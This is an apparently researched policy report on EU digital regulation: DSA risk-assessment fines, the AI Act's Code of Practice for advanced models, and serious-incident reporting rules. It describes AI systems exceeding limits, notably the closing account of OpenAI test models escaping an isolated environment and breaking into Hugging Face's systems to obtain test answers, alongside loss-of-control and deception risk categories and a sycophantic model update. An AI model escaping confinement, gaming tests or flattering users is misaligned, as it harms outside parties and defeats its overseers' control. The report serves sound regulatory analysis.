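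X's fine was the first under the DSA, but it concerned transparency. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that X's paid blue tick misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams, and that its advert archive was unreliable. According to Peers, X and its owner, Elon Musk, have challenged the decision in court. A separate investigation into how X handles illegal content and disinformation, which would test the risk duties, had not produced a preliminary finding by February 2026.

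Temu was the first company found to have broken the duty to assess risk. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three faults in the company's 2024 assessment. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own marketplace. It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal items. It had also not properly examined how its recommender systems and its programmes that pay influencers to promote products could spread those items.

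To prove the underestimate, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities and Temu's replies to two formal demands for information.

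AliExpress broke its duties to both assess and reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the company had not properly checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings and overrated its systems for detecting and removing illegal goods. In its own trials, the Commission found that AliExpress often promoted these goods to shoppers before removing them.

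AliExpress had also relied on a single measure that did not show whether sellers relisted banned products with slight changes. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 dangerous toys and sellers relist 900 of them with new photographs. The marketplace would count 1,000 removals, but customers could still buy almost as many dangerous toys as before.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and reportedly plans to appeal (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026). It argues that the Commission gave it too little credit for its improvements and voluntary commitments. In June 2025, the Commission had made some of those commitments binding, including those on the transparency of adverts and recommender systems. On the same day, it issued the preliminary finding on illegal products that led to the fine (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments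 offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*).

Both fines for breaking the risk duties concern illegal products, which are unusually easy to test. A laboratory can establish that a charger is dangerous, and the law already sets safety requirements for chargers. There is no similar test for whether a feed has worsened a teenager's depression. The cases about addictive design would show whether the duties also work for that kind of harm, but all were still at the preliminary stage in early December 2026, and TikTok strongly disputes the findings against it.

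Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its case against Temu on 31 October 2024 and fined the company almost 19 months later over a 2024 risk assessment. Companies have to assess their risks every year, so a company can use a poor method at least once more before the Commission rules against it.

### What researchers have obtained

Researchers have had trouble obtaining both the public and the non-public data that Article 40 covers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X's procedures for obtaining public data were full of obstacles, which undermined research into several systemic risks. On 16 July 2026, more than seven months after fining X, the Commission accepted the company's plan to correct the problem. By February 2026, it had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to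 give researchers proper access.

Access to non-public data started later. The detailed rules were still a draft in May 2025 and took effect that October. In its July 2026 overview, the Board still said that research using this access would inform future editions. The procedure is too new to call a failure, but it had not yet supplied the independent check on companies' claims that lawmakers intended. Another obstacle is that public and private funders have cut back on research into platform governance, as Tech Policy Press reported in February 2026.

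Some of the most useful evidence has come from elsewhere. The documents about TikTok's screen-time tools came out in US lawsuits, and the Commission paid for its own tests of Temu's products. Outside groups have also studied platforms without waiting for special access. The Board lists an October 2025 Amnesty International publication whose title describes TikTok as "still steering" vulnerable children towards depressive and suicidal content. The Commission issued its preliminary finding on TikTok's feed 13 months later.

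### Are weak assessments still useful?

Sarah K (2026), writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argues in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the duties have become a real tool for holding companies to account. She points out that the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to under-13s "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta had not taken proper account of outside evidence on how many young children use its services or how vulnerable they are. On this view, a weak assessment is useful because the Commission can penalise the company for it.

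The Temu case supports her argument. The Commission fined Temu for its poor risk assessment alone, without having to prove that any particular safeguard had failed. Without the duty to assess, the Commission would have needed another legal ground, even with the same evidence of dangerous chargers.

But Temu's assessment did not reveal the problem to the Commission, which needed laboratory tests, customs data and formal demands to show how far the company had underestimated it. If the Commission has to gather independent evidence each time, self-assessment saves it much less work than the law's design suggests. The assessment is then useful mainly as a written commitment that the Commission can compare with other evidence.

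The vagueness of "systemic risk" has mattered more for some harms than for others. Amazon challenged its designation, arguing that online shops do not pose systemic risks. The EU's General Court disagreed because marketplaces can spread illegal content, though Amazon has appealed. The ruling and the Temu and AliExpress decisions give marketplaces a fairly clear idea of what to assess. They should use evidence from their own service, test products, and examine whether their recommendations promote illegal products.

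Companies have less guidance on civic discourse or mental health. As of November 2025, the DSA's systemic-risk provisions had not led to a fine (Jóźwiak, 2025). Major enforcement against marketplaces came in 2026, but social networks still have no final decision to consult on how to measure polarisation, and the Board has not suggested a method.

The criticism of self-assessment is therefore partly right. Companies have used their freedom to avoid awkward measurements, and paid auditors have not reliably made up for it. The Commission can punish bad assessments where illegal products are concerned, but it has not yet shown that it can do so for the harms that most worry critics of social media. Enforcement also depends on the Commission's capacity to investigate, and three fines in the DSA's first three years suggest that a company with a mediocre assessment could reasonably expect not to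 be fined.

### Has harm fallen?

Published reports now cover more risks, especially those to children and those from generative AI, and more companies compare their practices with official guidelines. This is evidence of better documentation. Company staff may also be looking for problems they used to ignore, but outsiders can't check that from the documents.

In a few cases, pressure under the DSA has changed a product. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app, which gave people points for watching videos, after the Commission threatened to order its suspension. Peers describes the programme as apparently designed to encourage addiction to social media, particularly among children. The withdrawal is better evidence that the duties work than a longer risk assessment would be, because people in the EU stopped being exposed to the feature. It doesn't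 show how much less time they spent on TikTok, since they could keep using the main app.

Agence Europe reported in February 2026 that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million, or about 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. Many people benefited by getting their posts or accounts back. But these reversals came through the DSA's rules on complaints and appeals, so they are not evidence that its duties on systemic risk work.

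A convincing test would measure the same harm before and after a company changed something. For example, the Commission could buy 100 randomly chosen chargers from Temu now and another 100 a year after the company carries out its action plan. If 40 of the first batch and 25 of the second failed a safety test, the failure rate would have fallen by 15 percentage points, though with samples this small the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. The Commission would also need to test chargers from a marketplace without such a plan, in case stricter customs checks had made all marketplaces safer.

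The Commission's tests were enough to show that Temu had underestimated the danger, but the public can't use them as a starting point for measuring progress. The Commission's announcement gave no exact failure rates, only phrases such as "a very high percentage", and didn't present the tested chargers as a random sample.

Companies are in the best position to test measures against harms caused by their platforms' design. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that risk assessments include user surveys and summarised results from the experiments that companies already run on their products. A platform could show a new break reminder to a random half of its teenage users and compare how many in each half watch videos after midnight. Unlike a list of safeguards, the comparison would give auditors and regulators a result to check.

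Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, doubts that fines alone will lead companies to make such changes. He also helped write the Knight-Georgetown review, so his view is not independent of it. By his figures, Meta takes in about $650 million a day, slightly more than AliExpress's entire fine, which Corder (2026) converts to $629 million. The maximum fine, 6% of annual turnover, equals about 22 days of a company's revenue and would be harder to ignore, but the Commission has not yet fined a social network for breaking the risk duties.

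Chapman wants independent monitors to track specific outcomes after each decision. The Commission has already tried something similar with AliExpress, whose 2025 commitments provide for an independent monitoring trustee. A trustee could, for example, count how often banned products reappear, which AliExpress's own measure left out.

The lack of evidence doesn't show that the duties have failed. In November 2025, the European Commission (2025) said implementation was at a "relatively early" stage, and it made its first decision on a risk assessment six months later. Companies have had little time to respond to the fines, and some of their changes may take years to affect users.

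The Commission's evaluation of the DSA, due by November 2027, is the next opportunity to collect better evidence. On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week public comment period on how the law has performed. The evaluation will cover how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). Public comments can help answer those questions, but to find out whether people are safer, the Commission will need repeated measurements, either from the companies or its own.

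## How much of the platform model did the EU adopt for general-purpose models?

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, two groups of researchers proposed applying parts of the DSA to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The EU later adopted the main idea for the most advanced general-purpose models by requiring their providers to look for systemic risks, reduce them and keep checking for them after release. It left out the DSA's compulsory yearly audit, most of its publication rules and its system for giving researchers data. The EU's voluntary code goes further than the DSA by allowing providers that follow it to release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

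### The 2023 proposals

At the time, the draft AI Act sorted systems by their provider's intended purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that this could not work for ChatGPT, which had no particular purpose. Its users decided whether it wrote a poem, graded an essay or judged a job application. It had also gained 100 million users within months, so nobody could predict all the harms it might cause.

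Helberger and Diakopoulos saw problems with two ways of fitting generative systems into the draft. If the high-risk duties applied only once someone used a system for a high-risk purpose, they would come too late, because any bias in the model would already have spread to many applications. The draft also let providers escape these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. But if every generative system counted as high-risk from the start, the law would over-regulate harmless uses.

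They therefore proposed a separate "general-risk" category, with a duty modelled on Article 34 of the DSA. Providers of very large generative models would have to regularly monitor their models' effects on fundamental rights and society, and reduce the risks they found. Lawmakers would struggle to keep a fixed list of dangerous uses up to date, while regular monitoring could detect harms that nobody had listed. The short essay does not specify how large a model would have to be to qualify, what its provider would measure or who would check the results.

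Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, were more interested in the DSA's rules on content moderation. They argued that these rules did not cover a standalone chatbot. The DSA applies to intermediaries such as hosts, and a host stores information that its users provide. A chatbot's user provides only a question, and the model writes the answer. EU case law pointed the same way, since a host can lose its legal status just by promoting its users' content. The DSA would apply once someone posted the chatbot's text on a social network, but by then the harm might be hard to stop. Most of the rules for platforms also exclude private messaging groups, where false stories spread too. (The Commission has since brought ChatGPT under the DSA by designating it as a very large search engine.)

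To close the gap, they proposed letting people report harmful output to the provider, which would have to review it and act. Reports from approved organisations, which the DSA calls trusted flaggers, would get priority. Models with a very large number of users would also undergo comprehensive audits.

Hacker and colleagues opposed requiring full risk management for the model itself. Under the draft, a provider would have had to identify every possible high-risk use of its model in medicine, hiring, education and other fields, assess the effects of each on health, safety and fundamental rights, and design safeguards for uses that might never exist. Only the largest companies could have afforded this. Hacker and colleagues compared a model to a screw, which has to meet aerospace standards if it goes into a spaceship but not if a DIY shop sells it. In their view, the company that puts a model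 to a high-risk use should manage the risk, and the law should compel the developer to help. They made an exception for discrimination, which they wanted developers to address in the training data.

Their objection is convincing against a duty to foresee every use, but weaker against monitoring, because a provider that observes how people use its model doesn't have to foresee those uses. They also acknowledged that, under their own solution, the companies using a model may know too little about it to manage its risks.

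### What became law

The final AI Act puts a duty to manage systemic risk on the model's provider, as Helberger and Diakopoulos had suggested, but only for the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Article 55 then gives the provider four duties:

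- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to track and report serious incidents, such as a death or a major security breach;
- to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

Article 55 gives little detail on how to do this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) provides most of it. Following this voluntary code is a recognised way for providers to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

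The Code largely avoids the problem of having to foresee every use by naming four risks that each provider must always assess:

- **Weapons:** helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyberattacks:** enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
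- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also list other risks that could be systemic. The Code suggests many candidates, including discrimination, harm to public mental health and damage to democratic processes, but the provider decides which of them count as systemic.

The Code contains little of the moderation system that Hacker and colleagues wanted. It mentions channels for reporting problems as one possible monitoring method, but it doesn't require a provider to review and act on each report of a harmful answer.

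### The continuous risk cycle

Before releasing a model, the provider carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The provider describes its methods in a Safety and Security Framework, which it must review at least every 12 months.

Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. It can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power used for each answer, or the tools available to the model. For example, a provider might test a model every three months, before extending access from a small group to the public, and before connecting it to a payment system. Under the DSA, the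 only comparable trigger between yearly assessments is the launch of a feature likely to have a critical impact.

After release, the provider must also monitor the model under Measure 3.5. The purpose is to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable and whether the provider has to update its report to the AI Office. If the provider runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products. The Code gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, including:

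- collecting users' feedback and paying people who find flaws;
- searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model;
- logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- gathering information about breaches of the model's terms of use;
- examining the model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

The provider must take this list into account but doesn't have to use every method. It must also give independent evaluators access to the model. Some of the methods would reveal little on their own. User ratings, for example, can reward harmful behaviour, as they may have done in OpenAI's sycophantic update. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring, which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could object if a provider relied on ratings alone.

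### Tiers and the decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.1, the provider must set measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, but may add other criteria. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the provider decides in advance what safeguards the next level would need. The provider must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

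This rule could matter for OpenAI. The company's own framework has two levels, and its model Astra has already reached the higher one, Critical, for cyber capability. If OpenAI used the same two levels to follow the Code, it would have to define a new tier for cyberattacks because Astra has already reached both.

The provider must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that tests missed some of its abilities, or that people get around the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a provider sets its next cyber tier at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its new model scores 43%. Users had found better ways to prompt the provider's earlier models after release, raising their scores by up to 10 points. With a 10-point margin, the provider would treat the new model as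 if it scored 53% and apply the next tier's safeguards now.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take measures such as delaying the release, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

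The DSA requires a platform to reduce its risks, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable before it continues to operate. The Code does require this, so it is stricter on paper. How strict it is in practice depends largely on the AI Office, because the provider sets the tiers, the size of the margin and the definition of "acceptable". The provider must justify these choices, but the Code gives no numerical limits.

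### Model Reports

The provider explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The full report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The provider has a reason to update the report if one of those conditions occurs, for example if users bypass a safeguard that the explanation depends on.

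Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been seriously weakened. Possible grounds include:

- a significant change in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools;
- a significant change in how people use the model or build it into products;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

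If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish both within a reasonable time after discovering the problem.

The provider must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe, for every systemic risk, as one that has already been through the process.

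Suppose a company releases its most capable model in March and gives it a web browser in May. If the browser weakens the case that the model is safe, the company must update its report before launching the browser. In June, a tutoring company connects the model to pupils' email accounts. The model's provider didn't make this change, so it may not have to update the report until it finds out. The next six-monthly update is due in November, unless an exception applies.

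The exception for unchanged models could leave a gap. A model could go from 1 million users to 100 million in six months without gaining any new ability. The Code lists the number of users as a source of risk but doesn't make clear whether growth alone would end the exception. The provider would still have to update the report if the growth seriously weakened its case, but it would be the first to judge whether that had happened. A very large platform, by contrast, must carry out its yearly assessment even if nothing about it has changed.

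### How the duties compare with the DSA

| | DSA | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Designation after reaching 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission |
| Risks | Four broad groups, including risks to elections, rights and well-being | Four named risks, plus others that the provider identifies as systemic |
| Timing | Yearly, and before launching certain features | Before release, then continuous monitoring and updates |
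| Compulsory audit | Yearly, by an independent auditor | None |
| Publication | Assessment, measures, audit report and reply | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Outside access | Researchers apply to a national regulator | The provider selects evaluators |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Removal from the market | A national court can restrict access as a last resort | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

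Because the two laws have different triggers, they can miss different services. A powerful model is subject to the AI Act's duties even if it has few customers, as Palumbo (2026) points out in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*. A weaker model with 50 million users may not be subject to them unless the Commission designates it.

The Code differs significantly from the platform rules in not requiring an audit. It usually requires outside evaluators to test what a model can do before release, but the provider itself reviews whether it has followed its own framework. An auditor would check whether the company had met its obligations. The platforms' record suggests that yearly audits would only partly solve the problem, since TikTok's auditor never checked whether the company's screen-time tool worked. But Pornhub's auditor did reject its client's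 arguments, and the Code has no equivalent of that yearly published verdict.

The Code requires much better evidence than the platforms gave in their risk reports, which were criticized mainly for containing few figures and no baselines. A Model Report must include all relevant test results, explain how the provider ran and scored each test, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The Code requires less detail about how the model is used after release. The report need only describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it.

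The public sees far less of this evidence than the AI Office does. A provider must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a model helps with biological weapons could be dangerous. But the campaigners and researchers who found the weaknesses in the platforms' reports would have much less evidence to examine, so the AI Office might be the only outsider able to notice a poor argument in a Model Report.

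*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine for model providers as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the AI Act's maximum would be €300 million, half the DSA's €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million under the AI Act and €6 million under the DSA. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €250 million.

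The Commission's power to order a model withdrawn may worry large companies more than the fine. The Commission can do this without the court order that the DSA requires for blocking a platform. Withdrawal would work well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but copies of an open-weight model would stay on other people's computers.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Legal scholars disagree about how far the DSA and the AI Act share an idea of systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the DSA identifies such risks better, although it never defines the term. Under the AI Act's definition, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at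 scale through the products built on a model.

The word "specific" causes most of the difficulty. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. If the type of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, hardly any would qualify, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under their reading, help with biological weapons qualifies if newer models help attackers much more than older ones do, but a risk that is equally high in both does not, however serious it is.

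Their best example is hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. They cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are old, but the comparison illustrates a legal problem, because if better models make fewer errors, the errors are hardly specific to the best models. One could reply that an advanced model's errors are more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them, but Hacker and colleagues think this argument works only in some situations. The problem doesn't arise under the DSA. If a very large search engine adds a chatbot that invents voting rules, the search engine's provider must assess the risk to elections, however advanced the model is.

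Under the AI Act's definition, an older model may also stop counting as one of the most advanced when better models appear, even if just as many people use it for the same purposes. A platform, by contrast, keeps its designation as long as it keeps its users. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit duties to certain models, for instance to spare small companies, but they want the law to present this as a practical choice, without implying that other models can't pose systemic risks.

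Palumbo finds the two concepts more alike. The DSA's list of risks is open-ended, and the AI Act's definition is nearly so, because it includes harm to "society as a whole". He also doubts that the AI Act's reference to the EU market makes much difference, since both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate that market. Hacker and colleagues call the reference a significant limitation, but they prefer to read "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights, so the two positions may differ little in practice.

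Palumbo is probably right that the AI Act's definition could cover almost any large social harm, but the Code's list of four named risks matters more to providers. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise, reached after tense negotiations, between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. They doubt that discrimination or hallucination will get much attention in practice, because neither is on the list. The risk of a chatbot flattering distressed users might be neglected for the same reason. A very large platform would have to assess its effect on mental well-being, while a model's provider could conclude that it need not, because weaker models flatter people just as much.

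The laws can also overlap when a very large platform builds a model into its service. Under a recital of the AI Act, a platform that complies with the DSA is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

A second article by Palumbo, *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (2025), raises a legal objection to both regimes. The EU's treaties reserve political choices for the legislature. According to the EU's Court of Justice, such choices involve weighing conflicting interests, and courts can't review them against objective criteria. Yet both laws let companies, under the Commission's supervision, decide how to protect contested values such as public security. For example, a provider that makes its model refuse more political questions to prevent manipulation is weighing fair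 elections against free expression, which is arguably a job for elected lawmakers.

This objection applies most clearly to the DSA's duty on civic discourse and the Code's category of harmful manipulation. It has less force for weapons, because almost everyone agrees on the aim. But someone still has to decide how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model.

### Who signed the Code

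By 1 August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, had signed. Many small companies with no systemic-risk model had also signed, but the Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on them.

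A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 if its model has systemic risk. It has to show compliance in another way, without the Code's ready-made structure of tiers and reports. This gives it more freedom but makes it harder to predict what the AI Office will accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Chinese press report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and obtain the access it needs to do so (Article 92), and require corrective measures (Article 93). Fines are also possible (Article 101).

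It used the first of these powers within weeks. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes earlier supervision as very cooperative. He writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have prepared their documents and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

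*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. Mills dates them to 1 September, but that was probably the day the Commission publicly confirmed them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

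A request for information is a mild measure, but TIC's en la Web puts the maximum penalty for a misleading answer at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaking the main duties. The DSA's limit for false information is 1%. The higher penalty could make self-assessment more reliable if the AI Office can tell when an answer is false.

It has set up other ways to get information for this purpose. The public can submit complaints, people who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially, and downstream providers have their own channel. The tutoring company in the earlier example could use that channel if the model's provider gave it inadequate technical documents. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

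Pressure to use the stronger powers grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to be more active. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

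The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November. No fine or forced withdrawal appears to have followed by early December. Under the DSA, the first fine came more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began, and the first fine for a poor risk assessment came almost six months after that.

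## How are serious AI incidents reported, and what did 2026 show?

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and since January 2026 California has required developers of such models to report some incidents to the state. These rules focus on grave harm, such as deaths. Two tests in July 2026 led to models attacking real outsiders, but nobody was physically hurt. It was doubtful whether anyone had to report these attacks, and much of what the public knows about them comes from accounts the organisations involved chose to publish.

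### What the Code requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
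| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Providers must report a breach sooner than a death, presumably because others can still limit the damage from a breach if they hear about it quickly. A provider must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model contributed, even indirectly.

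Evidence is often scattered and may be overwritten before the provider learns of the incident, so the Code also requires providers to keep track of relevant information in advance. They must check police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell downstream providers and users how to report problems.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't know something yet, it can say so. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The updates add an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

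The provider must submit a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved when the provider has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so one could stay open for years as long as the provider kept sending updates. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

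Under the Code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission repeats this in the reporting template it published in November 2025, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may encourage companies to report early, but it doesn't guarantee them immunity.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the same harms as the Code's table except security breaches. Because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, a provider could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms the Act lists. The AI Office could reply that a five-day deadline for breaches would be pointless if nobody had to report them. DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised the definition's terms as vague.

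Article 73 of the Act uses the same definition for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, usually within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. That system will not start before December 2027.

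California's law is much narrower. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
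- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident of certain kinds;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

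New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This deadline is shorter than California's, but it will make little difference to the reporting of most security breaches if New York interprets "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California does.

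### An example: a breach discovered on 1 March 2027

In a hypothetical example, a provider that has signed the Code learns on 1 March 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a European hospital group and steal patients' records. The provider is large enough for both state laws to apply. It sends its first report to the AI Office on the last permitted day and resolves the incident on 10 May.

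| Date | Report | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | To New York, after 72 hours | Only if the breach is a critical safety incident |
| 6 March | First report to the AI Office, after 5 days | Probably |
| 16 March | To California, after 15 days | Probably not |
| 3 April and 1 May | Updates to the AI Office | Yes, if the first report was required |
| 9 July | Final report to the AI Office | Yes, if the first report was required |

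No report will be due under Article 73, because the rules for high-risk systems will not yet apply. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system built on the model might also have to report if its system contributed to the breach.

If the attack also shut down the hospitals, the first report to the AI Office might be due on 3 March. But that deadline applies only to disruption that is "serious and irreversible", and it isn't clear whether a week-long closure would qualify. If a patient died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere, the ten-day deadline for reporting a death would fall on 11 March, and the provider would have to decide whether its model had indirectly led to the death.

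The start of the reporting period could also be disputed. Suppose an analyst at the provider noticed suspicious requests on 22 February and thought they were probably connected with the attack. If that means the company became aware of its model's involvement that day, its first report was due on 27 February and is already late. This reading would give providers a reason to delay writing down their suspicions, because those that investigate carefully before drawing conclusions would get more time to report.

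In California, the theft might not count, mainly because stealing records injures nobody directly and the damage would probably be below $1 billion. Even a much more expensive attack might not count, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The definition also covers a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, but the criminals were directing this one.

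### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped that environment and, to get the answers to the test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

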